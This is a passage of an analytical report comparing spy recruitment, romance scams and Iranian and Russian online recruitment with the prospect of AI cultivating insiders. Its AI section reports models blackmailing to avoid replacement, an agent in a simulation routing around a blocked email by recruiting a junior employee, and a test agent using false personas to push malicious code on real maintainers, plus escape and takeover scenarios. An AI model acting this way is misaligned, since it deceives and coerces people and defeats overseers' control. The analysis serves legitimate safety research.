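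In the East German cases the CIA describes, the women supplied documents and information, and none sabotaged anything. A secretary who copied a telegram left the original in place, so she could return to work the next morning and copy another.

Even selected and trained men often failed. Three Romeos failed to win over one NATO interpreter before a fourth, who claimed to be a Danish intelligence officer, succeeded. She later felt so guilty that she wanted to confess, so the service sent a colleague disguised as a Danish-speaking priest, who absolved her and encouraged her to go on spying. Many other women ended the relationship when the man asked them to spy. The Romeos almost always asked in a neutral country, so they could escape if the answer was no.

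Women who had agreed to spy out of love usually stopped when the affair ended, and they typically turned away any other man the East Germans sent. Others who had come to enjoy espionage itself often accepted a replacement.

Detection or betrayal ended many of the cases. Within a month of an important East German's defection in 1979, West German authorities accused six secretaries of spying, and four of them fled east, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. According to the CIA, West Germany prosecuted 40 women over four decades.

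The embassy translator received a two-year suspended sentence and a fine. A chancellery secretary code-named Inge, whose wedding to her Romeo the East Germans had staged, received four years and three months, and Höke received eight years. Courts never convicted the Romeos. The East Germans destroyed the records of their sources in 1990, so researchers are unlikely to learn how many approaches failed for each one that worked.

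### One recruit through the cycle

The CIA's account includes an unnamed woman who became the most highly placed woman in West German foreign intelligence. She is evidently Gabriele Gast, an analyst whose Romeo, according to NDTV, went by "Karl-Heinz".

The East Germans spotted her before she had any secrets to give. She was in East Germany working on her doctoral thesis, which made her the kind of promising student that Bruslov and colleagues told KGB officers to look for. Karl-Heinz, posing as a mechanic, spent a summer with her, which gave him time to assess her and develop the relationship. Then he told her who he was. Because they were in East Germany, he was in little danger of arrest if she walked away, but she was fascinated.

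Her handlers worked with her for years before she gave them anything important. She travelled east every three months to see him and to train in espionage, and they became engaged. In 1973 she joined the West German foreign intelligence service as a political analyst. She microfilmed documents and hid the film in fake deodorant bottles, which she first left in the toilet tanks of trains to East Germany. Her handlers decided this was too risky, so she began passing the film to another woman in the changing rooms of a Munich swimming pool.

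She spied for about 17 years. In 1990 a senior East German officer gave her name to the West in return for immunity, and the authorities arrested her as she crossed the border with Austria on her way to a last meeting with her handlers.

Sources disagree about her motive. The CIA says she loved the excitement of espionage more than she loved her Romeo. NDTV says she believed she was spying for their future together and later felt used. Both could be partly right, since her motive may have changed over 17 years.

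### What the handler does next

Once a recruit has agreed, the handler has to keep the person willing and undetected, and find out whether the information is genuine. Victor Cherkashin, a KGB officer at the Soviet embassy in Washington, did much of this in a single conversation with Ames. According to Cherkashin's memoir, which Burkett draws on, he told Ames that the KGB's only real concern was Ames's safety, then asked which CIA sources inside the KGB might be able to expose him. In response, Ames, who had come to sell far less, wrote down the name of virtually every source the CIA had in the Soviet Union.

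The KGB also paid Ames an estimated $2.7 million. Such payments are hard to manage. Ames's spending helped to expose him, including a house he bought for more than $500,000 in cash on a salary of under $70,000. Withholding money also causes problems. Burkett quotes Christopher Felix, a former operations officer who had seen American handlers cut off funds to enforce discipline and often get unreliable information as a result.

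For safety, the handler trains the recruit to travel to meetings discreetly and breaks off contact if the recruit begins to make mistakes. Burkett writes that many recruits burn out or break down under the strain of a double life. The handler may be the only person they can talk to about it, which presumably strengthens the relationship.

Handlers also test recruits, because a hostile service may have planted them. In the 1969 KGB notes, an editor code-named Hopper criticised American policy and offered to report on a reactionary organisation. When the KGB officer checked with Moscow, he learned that Hopper had been spying on the Soviets for German intelligence since 1933. Burkett suggests subtler tests of the handler's influence, based on whether the recruit reveals his sources, admits to not knowing something, hands over material that could get him into trouble, and follows instructions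 about meetings.

### Why officers met recruits in person

In The Daily Beast's *This Is How the Russians Recruit You*, an American describes how Russian officers tried to recruit him. He wrote that they refused to do business by phone or email and always chose to meet in person. He thought the process was meant to limit their exposure while giving them the best chance to assess him.

The first of these reasons, security, was stronger when the alternative to meeting was a telephone that could be tapped. The FBI tapped Kuo's phone and email, but it also hid a camera in his rental car and filmed him putting a bundle of cash in Bergersen's shirt pocket, so meeting wasn't safe either. Encrypted messaging has probably weakened the security argument further.

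A better reason to meet in person is assessment. An officer can see whether somebody hesitates, drinks too much or looks frightened, and a planted source has to keep up the act for hours. The recruit can also judge the officer. Burkett thinks the handler's presence is the strongest form of social proof, because it keeps reminding the recruit that an organisation supports them in taking the risk. It is uncertain how much of this would work through a screen. The services' preference for meeting is evidence of what worked for them, but they rarely had reason to try winning somebody over entirely at a distance.

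Scam syndicates have built their business on doing so, for a different purpose.

| | Romance-baiting | Recruiting a spy |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Hook, Line, Sinker | Spotting, assessing, developing, pitching, handling, ending |
| Goal | The victim's savings | Secrets, for as long as the recruit has access |
| Duration | Weeks or months | Often months or years before the pitch, then sometimes decades |
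| What the recruiter asks for | Deposits that the victim believes are investments | Something trivial at first, then secret documents |
| Who closes | A senior specialist who takes over from a low-level worker | Usually the person who built the relationship |

A scam syndicate can bring in a new closer without the victim noticing, because the persona stays the same. When the East Germans sent a second man, the woman could see that he was not the first. A recruiter who existed only as text and video would never have to be replaced like this, but could not meet the recruit in person.

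## The case that AI will cultivate insiders at scale

Spies and scammers know how to win people's trust, but both are short of people who can do it. An intelligence officer may need years to win over one target, and scam syndicates need compounds full of workers to write their messages.

People who expect AI to cultivate insiders at scale argue that it removes the limit on how many people a recruiter can court. Most of the work consists of writing messages, remembering the replies and asking about them the next day. A language model can do that in any language and at any hour, and each additional conversation adds little cost. An officer who once had time to court one engineer at a power station could have an AI system court all the engineers there for a year. He would lose little if nearly all of those friendships led nowhere, and he might need only one to succeed.

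The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that cultivating someone happens mostly through text. That is true of the syndicates' Line stage, but intelligence officers preferred to meet their recruits, partly to watch them. Supporters can make the plausible but unproven reply that someone who writes to a friend every day for a year also reveals a lot, and that an AI system could keep a record of all of it.

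### Likely to try, likely to succeed

Dassanayake and colleagues make the argument in detail for one setting, in which an AI company uses a misaligned AI internally and its employees work with it every day. They claim that the AI would probably try to manipulate staff, that it would probably succeed unless the company had prepared for it, and that the results could be catastrophic.

Some researchers expect AI systems to try to cultivate insiders because almost any goal is easier to pursue with fewer restrictions. A misaligned system would therefore have a reason to escape its restrictions, and people are often the weakest point in an organisation's security. The researchers also note that models already deceive people. In one experiment they cite, models trained to please users learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else.

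They expect success "within the next few years" for several reasons. In some controlled studies, models already persuade about as well as people, and larger models do better. An AI system can work on many employees "without fatigue or hesitation" and use what it learns about each of them. Its training data probably also included the literature on recruiting spies, for which the researchers cite Burkett's article. Most existing safeguards check for malicious code, but an attempt to persuade somebody can look just like helpful advice.

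The catastrophe would follow if an employee helped the system copy its weights to an outside server. The system could then make more copies of itself, gather resources and perhaps turn to cyberattacks or biological weapons.

These claims have to hold together. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 10 per cent chance of trying, a 5 per cent chance of succeeding if it tries, and a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it succeeds. The overall chance is then

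0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Dassanayake and colleagues argue that even modest probabilities deserve serious attention when the outcome could be so bad. This is a good reason to take precautions, but a much weaker reason to expect the outcome. They also concede that the models of 2025 probably could not sustain a real campaign of manipulation, so their second claim is a forecast.

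A researcher at an AI company talks to the AI all day as part of the job, so the AI starts with a relationship and a record of being useful. A control-room operator at a power company would be in the same position only if the company had given its staff an AI assistant. Otherwise the AI would have to befriend the operator from outside, as a scammer does.

### Staff who take the AI's side

Dassanayake and colleagues describe three types of manipulation (incentives, persuasion and deception), and all three can lead to the same act. An engineer might skip a safety check because somebody pays him to, because he has come to think it pointless, or because he wrongly believes a colleague has already done it. The deception could be as simple as leaving out a fact, and the persuasion could rest on reasons that seem valid.

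The researchers define a manipulation attack by its purpose, which is to sway employees towards outcomes that benefit the misaligned AI and harm the employees or their company. Even a well-reasoned argument can therefore count as manipulation. A monitor that reads one message at a time would have trouble recognising such an attack, because each message might be polite, accurate and sensible.

Some employees might even become sincere advocates for the AI. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine a system that persuades staff that its interests matter morally, and that respecting them requires giving it more freedom than the safety rules allow. The researchers take no position on whether AI systems have such interests, but argue that an employee who believed they do could weaken the company's defences while convinced of doing the right thing.

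Such a person would be hard to catch. Checks on staff in sensitive posts might reveal nothing, because a sincere advocate would act out of conviction, as Ana Montes did when she spied for Cuba. But belief in an AI's cause would more naturally lead someone to loosen the restrictions on that AI than to cut off a town's electricity. An operator would need some further reason to think a blackout was right.

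### How models have behaved in simulations

In 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional workplace. The model received information that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and it attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of these simulations. The software blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's finding that other models had the same problem. The company tested 16 models, and those from every developer resorted to blackmail, leaks or similar acts in at least some cases where they had no other way to avoid replacement or reach their goals.

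The blackmail is evidence that the model would coerce someone in a situation that Anthropic built to leave few alternatives. It doesn't show that the coercion would work, because the engineer was fictional and no real person had to decide whether to give in. The model also didn't have to cultivate anyone to learn the secret, because Anthropic had written it into the scenario.

According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has attempted blackmail in the company's follow-up evaluation, where Opus 4 did so up to 96 per cent of the time. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the models' initial training on text, and that the later safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, did too little to discourage it in models that could also take actions.

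A perfect score on a familiar test is limited evidence of how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic found that training a model on close copies of the test reduced blackmail without improving the model's behaviour in a separate assessment. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, report that suppressing one model's internal signs of this recognition raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7 per cent. Since that is far below the earlier rates, much of the improvement is probably real.

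Another simulation by Lynch and colleagues comes closer to cultivation. Claude Opus 4.5 played Atlas, an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic. Atlas first helped Jenny, a junior researcher, report a bug that turned out to be real. Atlas then found files suggesting that the company was about to exaggerate how well a new model resisted misuse. It raised this with managers and then with the company's leaders, who said they were confident in the result.

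After the model's release, the employee in charge of the evaluation resigned and the files disappeared from the shared drive. Atlas tried to email outside auditors, but the system blocked the message. In its private reasoning, Atlas then listed Jenny as "scared but possibly willing to act". It sent her the evidence, warned her that the evidence might soon disappear, and told her that other laboratories were praising the false claim. When she asked for help with the wording, Atlas drafted an innocent-looking question, which she posted in a channel that outside researchers could read.

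Atlas had a legitimate concern, and it repeatedly told Jenny that it would not ask her to sacrifice her career. Even so, it acted in ways a case officer would recognise. It had helped her before it needed anything, it turned to her when it could not act itself, and it presented the decisive step as a small one.

Another AI model played Jenny in the simulation, so her agreement shows little about how a frightened employee would respond to recruitment. The researchers were also searching for failures and could not reliably count this one automatically, so they give no rate for it. But they found the same pattern, or more overt versions of it, in runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

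### Real people who refused

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some of its test agents had been targeting real people when they were supposed to be solving a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and a single agent caused most of the trouble.

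That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, where human maintainers decide which changes to accept. It researched the maintainers and created several false identities to put pressure on one of them. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* (2026), one false account claimed to have reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the review. When somebody outside the test called the code malicious, the agent denied it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent then swapped in a new malicious version while claiming to have fixed a mistake. A maintainer rejected the code. The episode lasted 34.5 hours.

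Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so this is stronger evidence of willingness than the blackmail test. But AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without exceeding its limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that fault.

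It is also unclear what the agent believed. At one point it reasoned that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the website that hosts the project, but it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. An agent that thought the maintainer was a character in a test may not have been willing to deceive someone it believed was real, though the maintainer would have suffered the same harm either way.

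The evidence of AI's ability is mixed. The agent planned a deception and ran several personas for a day and a half, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. But the original agent failed to win over one careful person. Its false reviews were a crude attempt at what Burkett calls social proof. It made its request first and invented the supporters afterwards. A patient recruiter does the reverse, so this failure is weak evidence about how a slower approach would fare. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

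Something similar had already happened outside a test. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (AI Incident Database, 2026) reproduces the account of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month. He rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human who understands each contribution. The agent researched his past work and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh called the attack ineffectual, and the agent later apologised.

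Shambaugh thought it likely that no human had ordered the attack, but when he wrote, he did not know who was running the agent. He also believed the same attack would already work on "the right person", somebody with more to hide or less support. The agent pressured him after a refusal and had not befriended him first.

### AI as a tool and AI as a recruiter

A person who uses AI to recruit insiders poses a different threat from an AI that recruits for itself. In the first case, a criminal or an intelligence officer chooses the target and supplies the motive, and the model helps with the conversation. Here the danger depends far more on whether the model refuses to help than on whether it would blackmail anyone on its own initiative. A recruiter who meets a refusal can try another model.

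The best evidence on this first threat comes from scam compounds, where people already use AI every day to win strangers' trust. But these scammers have sought their victims' savings, not access to their workplaces.

The blackmail test and the Atlas simulation are relevant to the second threat, because the models chose to act against the people they worked for. AISI's agent falls between the two threats, since it was pursuing a task that humans had set but used methods that nobody had requested. Evidence about ability is relevant to both, because a model that could win over a technician for its own ends could presumably do so for a foreign government too.

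AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* imagines a chief executive who has his company's AI systems secretly trained to be loyal to him. He gets the access he lacks from a few submissive employees by pretending to investigate spies. The forecasters note that an AI serving such a man and an AI exploiting him would look "basically identical from the outside". They add that powerful AI may largely remove the need for human allies, in which case neither the executive nor the AI would have much reason to cultivate anyone.

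### Moving one person to one act

Later in that scenario, the AI makes the executive popular by adjusting what people see on social media. One reader objected that although there is plenty of research on nudging large groups, nobody had shown how an AI would go from that to persuading a particular person to do a particular thing.

The strongest objection to the case for cultivation at scale is that shifting average opinion is different from recruiting an insider. A message that shifts average opinion by a few points may have moved only people who were already close to changing their minds, but a recruiter needs one of a small number of operators to do something specific, which might be a crime.

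Some evidence concerns individuals and specific acts. Dassanayake and colleagues cite tests in which models tried to trick participants into clicking a suspicious link or running code. The testers found manipulation and deception to be the most advanced of the dangerous abilities they measured. Clicking a link requires very little of a participant, though. Romance-baiting victims have made payments that ruined them after relationships conducted mainly in text, but a human specialist usually persuaded them to pay.

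A recruiter also has more choice of targets than the objection implies. Scammers don't need any particular stranger to pay, because they can move on to another. An AI could do the same with people who have a certain kind of access, if there were enough of them to make up for a low success rate. If only three people held the necessary post, it would have to win over one of them, and the only two maintainers AI agents are known to have pressured both refused.

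## The case that remote recruiters get errands, not sabotage by insiders

AI agents have had few chances to win over real people, but governments have been hiring strangers through messaging apps for years. Courts, police and journalists have published a good deal about Iran's campaign in Israel and Russia's across Europe.

People who doubt that AI could turn insiders can point to this record. Strangers recruited online mostly do small jobs for pay, the police catch many of them, and few have access to anything that matters. Both governments have trained officers, money and a strong motive. If even they cannot remotely recruit a worker to wreck a system, a chatbot probably won't do much better.

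### How Iran recruits Israelis

First contact is usually an anonymous message. Ynet's *How Iran built a spy ring in Israel*, which summarises the Guardian's reading of court papers, describes a text from a supposed news agency that offered to buy information about the war. A text to an Arab Israeli appealed to Muslim unity instead. A link led to Telegram, a messaging app, where an operator, sometimes using a Hebrew name, offered money for simple tasks. Anyone interested had to open accounts to receive the payments.

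The operators seem to recruit whoever answers. On one day in December 2025, thousands of Israelis received a text in English inviting them to cooperate with Iranian intelligence, according to *Thousands of Israelis receive text messages from Iranian Intelligence* (Shoval, 2025).

The tasks then become more serious. Ynet describes an Israeli man whose first job, worth nearly $1,000, was to check whether somebody had buried a black bag in a park. He found no bag and sent a video as proof. He then hung posters and sprayed graffiti against the prime minister, and later photographed the home of a nuclear scientist at the Weizmann Institute, a research centre. His handlers offered him $60,000 to kill the whole household and set fire to the home. Prosecutors say he accepted and hired four local criminals, but in September 2024 the group found a security guard at the institute and drove away. The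 next day the man went back and photographed the scientist's car for $709. He refused to put a tracking device on it when the handlers asked.

Oddly, one man was willing to arrange a murder but refused to plant a tracker. Perhaps he objected less to the harm than to doing the risky part himself. If so, the seriousness of an act is a poor guide to whether a recruit will agree to it.

An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post lists what handlers pay, based on research by the Dor Moriah Analytical Center. Graffiti or photographs of public places earn $50 to $200, arson or watching shopping malls and hospitals earns $200 to $1,000, and photographing military sites earns $1,000 to $5,000. For preparing an assassination, handlers promise $60,000 to $200,000. They evidently don't keep to these rates, since the park search paid far more than the lowest one. The jump to assassination is much larger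 than the earlier ones, because the money rises at least twelvefold and the recruit has to help kill someone.

The Washington Institute's *Spy Versus Spy*, by analysts who track Iranian plots abroad, reports that some recruits were planning murders only nine days after being recruited. The analysts count 39 Iranian plots in Israel between 2013 and 2025, 31 of them involving Israeli citizens. None led to a successful assassination or targeted attack, although the Israeli authorities say they stopped several at the last minute.

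Many recruits refused to commit violence. Crissy's *Spies among us* reviews 35 cases that the authorities had made public by December 2025. In one, a religious student agreed to bury cash, hang posters and leave a sheep's head at an ambassador's home, but would not commit murder or arson. A family network that photographed military sites for Iran declined to look for a hitman. But All Israel News' *Over the past two years, Tehran tried to build a spy ring* describes two men, aged 18 and 20, who reportedly agreed to train abroad to kill a scientist for $60,000. Police arrested them before they left the country, and their agreement is weak evidence that they would have gone through with the killing.

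These accounts mostly rest on what investigators and prosecutors allege, and many of the cases have yet to reach a verdict.

### How many recruits, and with what access

Prosecutors indicted 25 Israelis and foreign residents for spying for Iran in 2025, and the security services thwarted 120 incidents, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of an annual report by the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency. Recruitment attempts rose by 400 per cent in a year.

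Indictments did not rise with the number of recruitment attempts. Israel Hayom's *From battlefield to cyberspace* (2024) reports 27 indictments in 2024. If both counts are right, the number of indictments per attempt fell by more than 80 per cent. Israelis may have become harder to recruit, perhaps because of the government's warning campaign, but the extra attempts may instead have been less careful, or investigators may have fallen behind. It is also unclear what the Shin Bet counts as an attempt.

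By mid-2026 the totals were larger. International Business Times UK's *At Least 60 Israelis Have Now Been Charged With Spying for Iran* cites a CNN count that starts in 2023. New Lines Magazine's *Dozens of Israelis Were Recruited via Telegram to Spy for Iran* (2026) summarises an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz that found at least 70 arrests. Nearly all the suspects came from poor or marginal backgrounds, most were young, and they typically earned a few hundred dollars at most. None had access to classified information.

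The last finding would be the sceptics' best evidence, but it conflicts with several indictments. Crissy reports that a reservist in the Iron Dome missile defence system, who had met his handler while looking for work online, began by spraying graffiti. He later sent footage of the system that contained information classified at the highest level, and received $2,500. Another reservist told his handler which bases he had served at, photographed areas inside them, and was offered 100,000 shekels to kill his commander.

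Similar cases followed. In March 2026 the authorities arrested two air force technicians who worked on F-15 fighters (Israel Hayom, *Two F-15 technicians arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran*, 2026). One allegedly passed on training material about the aircraft's systems and pictures from inside a base. In September the authorities arrested a soldier who had been in touch with Iranian handlers for about a year (Fabian, *IDF soldier charged over spying for Iran in exchange for cryptocurrency*). Haaretz may have left out people charged by military prosecutors or meant something narrower by "access".

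Israel's conscription probably explains much of this. Most young Jewish Israelis serve in the military, so a recruiter who messages young people at random will reach soldiers, much as the scam compound in Myanmar reached a port officer and a security guard. Only a small share of the public works at a power company, so the same method would find far fewer people with useful access there.

But some handlers have begun to look for access. The soldier arrested in September gave his handler details of his comrades, knowing that the handler would try to recruit them. He also shared a Telegram group for young people about to enlist, which the handler joined. *Israeli who served in classified IDF unit charged with spying for Iran* (Cohen and Ben Kimon, 2026) describes a handler who asked a man to recruit another soldier.

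Two civilians more closely resemble the workers this report is about. Crissy describes an instrumentation engineer at a chemicals company who contacted Iran himself and offered to sell information, claiming to have access to the nuclear research centre at Dimona. Because he volunteered, his case is not evidence of what recruiters can achieve. Ynet reports that the other, an ambulance driver, allegedly used his access on behalf of Iranian handlers to photograph hospitals' emergency preparations.

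In all these cases, the recruits with access supplied information and did not damage the equipment they looked after. This fits the sceptics' view and matches the East German Romeo cases. But the published accounts don't describe a handler asking an F-15 technician to damage an aircraft. The technicians told investigators that they had refused "missions involving weapons", and the requests Crissy lists are mostly for pictures, vandalism, arson or killings. Handlers rarely seem to have asked for sabotage at work, so there are few recorded refusals of it.

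Information can also do serious harm. Seven Israelis who had emigrated from Azerbaijan photographed military sites for Iran over about two years. According to the New York Post's *7 Israelis charged with spying for Iran allegedly carried out 600 missions*, they received $300,000 for more than 600 missions, or about $500 per mission. Israel Hayom (2024) reports that one site was the training base of the Golani infantry brigade, where a Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers.

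Nobody has shown publicly that the drone's operators used the photographs. Iran and its allies had reason to attack such places anyway, and a large base is hard to hide. But according to All Israel News, the authorities claim that Iran got better data on some sites by having many recruits film them. Several of those sites, including Haifa's port and the Nevatim air base, came under missile attack in June 2025.

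### Russia's disposable agents in Europe

Russia's campaign is stronger evidence against the claim that remote recruiters only get people to run errands. Its recruiters hire what European officials call disposable agents, people who carry out one or a few hostile acts for a state, usually for small sums.

The fullest public count comes from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research foundation in The Hague, and GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) lists 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, with 172 identified perpetrators. About 95 per cent of the perpetrators were ordinary citizens with no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Forty-four had criminal records, 25 were 21 or younger, and 26 clearly supported the Kremlin. Roughly 90 per cent worked with at least one other person.

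Money was the main motive, and even most of those who believed in the cause took it. Handlers, including Iran's, often began with a simple, very low-paid task, then raised both the difficulty and the pay. People who travelled to another country for the job typically got a few hundred euros, while committed supporters often got several thousand for more ambitious attacks.

*Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, from the London defence institute RUSI, gives more detail on prices. Its figures come mainly from an expert workshop in Warsaw and some interviews, so they are examples investigators had seen, not averages. Recruiters offered a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for crimes as serious as murder. One participant said recruiters often offered Ukrainians about a tenth of what recruits in Western Europe got. Several saboteurs never received their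 money. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius got a used car instead of the €10,000 his recruiters had promised.

Despite the low pay, most of the known attacks went ahead. The first ICCT and GLOBSEC study covered 110 acts up to July 2025, of which the authorities prevented 21 and the other 89 succeeded, according to Fakti, a Bulgarian news site. "Succeeded" may mean only that somebody carried out the act, and the authorities probably stopped more plots than they announced. Even a failed attack can serve Russia because, as RUSI's participants pointed out, it spreads fear and uses up police time.

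Some of the acts were more than errands. Parcels with incendiary devices went off at DHL sites in Leipzig, Warsaw and Birmingham in 2024, and arsonists attacked a large Warsaw shopping centre. In November 2025 three Ukrainians blew up railway track in eastern Poland, and a train narrowly missed the damaged section. The railway attack is weaker evidence of what strangers will do, because one of the three reportedly had a longer relationship with Russian intelligence. But the campaign as a whole shows that people hired online will commit serious sabotage for money.

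The perpetrators mostly acted as outsiders. ICCT does not count how many held a trusted job at the place they attacked, but about half lived in another country and came only for the operation, so those people are very unlikely to have worked there. The rest were mainly migrants in insecure circumstances, criminals, very young people and sympathisers. In the incidents ICCT describes, the attackers posted parcels, set fires and placed explosives, all of which a stranger can do. The closest case to an exception is a Latvian plot to burn a truck inside a critical infrastructure site, and ICCT doesn't explain how the plotters meant to get in.

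The recruiters weren't trying to find insiders, though. When some workshop participants posed as applicants on Telegram, the recruiters asked only for a copy of a passport or basic personal details, checked nothing, and offered a list of tasks to choose from. An outsider can burn down a warehouse, so Russia had little reason to spend months recruiting an employee. The lack of insiders is therefore only weak evidence that Russia could not have recruited them.

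### Were the handlers simply in too much of a hurry?

Israeli authorities think Iran got poor results because its handlers were too impatient and moved from graffiti to assassination before the recruits were ready, according to All Israel News. Israel, by contrast, spent years recruiting and training people inside Iran. Analysts at the Washington Institute say some of these recruits smuggled in vehicles that attackers used against Iranian air defences in June 2025. Israeli officials told ProPublica that commando attacks by the Mossad's recruits were pivotal to the air campaign.

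If the officials are right, Iran's record is evidence of bad handling, not of a limit on what remote recruits will do. The case of the F-15 technicians best supports this view. Their handlers broke off contact after the two refused the missions involving weapons, although one had already supplied material on fighter systems and both allegedly kept trying to resume contact for money. A patient case officer would probably have stayed in touch and kept asking for documents.

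Even a patient officer might not have got them to damage an aircraft. Longer contact with recruits in Israel has mostly led to more errands. *Four Israeli Women Arrested For Providing Intelligence To Iran* describes women who had been in touch with an Iranian, some of them for several years, and who allegedly sent photographs of American diplomatic missions, a polling station and a shopping mall. A couple from the town of Lod worked with Iranian agents from 2021 and allegedly earned about $26,000. The Azerbaijani group went further. After two years its members were watching a senior military figure whom their handlers wanted dead, and this surveillance led the authorities to notice them.

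However, most of these people had no special access, and a patient recruiter can't give it to them. The soldier arrested in September 2026 is more relevant, since he had access and about a year with his handlers. He allegedly gave them bases' coordinates and details of the military's readiness, but the charges don't include sabotage.

The Mossad's success is also an imperfect comparison. Unlike a Telegram handler, the Mossad vetted and trained its recruits. Smuggling in the vehicles was serious sabotage, but it helped an attack from outside, and the smugglers did not need jobs at an air-defence site to do it.

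The handlers may have hurried because their time was scarcer than new recruits. A handler who can text thousands of people has little reason to spend time winning over a reluctant one. AI could change this, because another month of friendly messages would take almost none of a handler's time.

The other possibility is that handlers hurry because they can't assess people at a distance. In a 2026 case reported in The Jerusalem Post, a young man falsely claimed to have served in military intelligence and allegedly received more than 60,000 shekels. He had a friend use AI to forge documents describing supposed secret plans to attack Iran. He told investigators that he had only been trying to scam the handler. A handler who can't meet a recruit in person may reasonably test him with tasks, and harder tasks are a better test. Using AI to hold long conversations with recruits would help less with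 this problem, since a liar can also keep talking for months, and can even use AI to do it.

### Recruits whom nobody catches

Nearly everything known about these campaigns comes from people who were caught or acts that were traced to a state. *Hired Hands of Hybrid War* (2025), a seminar summary from the Estonian defence institute ICDS, warns that the real scale must be much larger. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Some of the 320 may have nothing to do with Russia. In most of them the culprit is unknown, so nobody can tell whether that person worked at the targeted site.

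The bias also affects the explanation that handlers are hasty. Impatient handlers push recruits into conspicuous acts, which makes those recruits easier to catch. Israeli officials may believe that Iran's handlers are impatient partly because those are the handlers whose recruits they catch.

The effect on the share of insiders could be large. Let s be the share of insiders among the recruits who get caught, a the chance that the authorities catch an outsider, and b the chance that they catch an insider. The true share of insiders is then

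(s/b) / (s/b + (1 − s)/a).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 per cent of those caught are insiders, and that the authorities catch 40 per cent of outsiders but only 10 per cent of insiders. The true share of insiders would then be about 17 per cent. Insiders have advantages, such as a reason to be in the building and to handle its documents, but colleagues can notice them and employers keep logs.

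The bias is probably stronger for spying than for sabotage. Nobody may ever notice copying of the kind the Romeos' secretaries did, but when a pump station fails or the lights go out, engineers look for the cause. Some deliberate damage will pass as a mistake, but a long run of serious insider sabotage would be hard to miss. So the lack of known cases is stronger evidence against remote recruits already sabotaging their workplaces than against their spying there.

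Sceptics can fairly claim that years of mass recruitment by two hostile states have not produced a well-documented case of a stranger online getting a trusted worker to wreck the system in his care. But some recruits have gone well beyond errands, burning buildings and mailing firebombs in Europe. The campaigns also did not test slow cultivation, because most recruits were offered one job and then a harder one, without the months of trust-building that a scam syndicate uses to get a retired man's savings.

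Offers as crude as these were enough to get secrets from an Iron Dome reservist for $2,500, which supports those who expect AI to cultivate insiders. But they have no comparable case of a recruit who went on to damage something at work. AI would be more patient than human recruiters, but when human recruiters have been patient, they have so far mainly obtained longer series of photographs.

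## The case that money and threats work without a relationship

Criminals who want something from inside a company often don't build a relationship with an employee first. They contact one, name a sum and explain the job, or they threaten exposure or violence. People who emphasize this see building a relationship as the slow way to reach an insider, and would expect AI mainly to produce more offers and threats.

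Court papers and company statements support much of this case. Criminals have bought passwords and customer records from employees for very little money. But some targets refused and immediately told their employers, which had consequences.

### Half a million dollars at Tesla

In July 2020 Egor Kriuchkov, a 27-year-old Russian, sent a WhatsApp message to an employee of a company in Nevada. The FBI's account of what followed, in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), does not name the company, but Elon Musk confirmed that it was Tesla (Pressman, 2020, *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions*).

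Kriuchkov and the employee had met in 2016, and a mutual acquaintance had given Kriuchkov the employee's number. Kriuchkov flew in on a tourist visa, took the employee and two of his associates to Lake Tahoe, and paid for the group's outings with what he said were gambling winnings. He tried to stay out of the photographs. On 3 August, after an evening of heavy drinking, he stacked their phones out of reach and said he belonged to a group that paid employees to put malware on their companies' networks, so that the group could copy data and demand a ransom. He offered the employee $500,000.

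The employee told Tesla's security office, and the company called the FBI. When the two men met again on 7 August, agents were watching and recording.

The employee reported an offer of $500,000. The judge who sentenced Kriuchkov gave the same figure, according to the Associated Press (2021). Many reports put the bribe at $1 million, a figure the employee himself named when he was already working with the FBI.

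Much of the later bargaining was about trust. The employee said he wanted $50,000 in advance in case the group cheated him. Kriuchkov asked what would stop the employee from taking the money and doing nothing. The group said it never paid in advance and suggested holding the money in an online escrow account. Kriuchkov then offered to promise the million dollars on video. The group eventually agreed to advance about $10,000 in bitcoin, but postponed the payment because it was busy with another target. The group's answers were genuine, although the employee was only playing a part. A bribe also needs some trust, and these criminals had to come up with substitutes for it as they negotiated.

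Kriuchkov said the group hoped to get $4 million from Tesla. It would pay $1 million to the employee, $250,000 for malware written for Tesla's network, and $250,000 to Kriuchkov, whose share it had halved so it could pay the employee more. That would leave the group $2.5 million. Criminals who pay out of the proceeds can offer far more than a salary, and they lose little when an approach fails.

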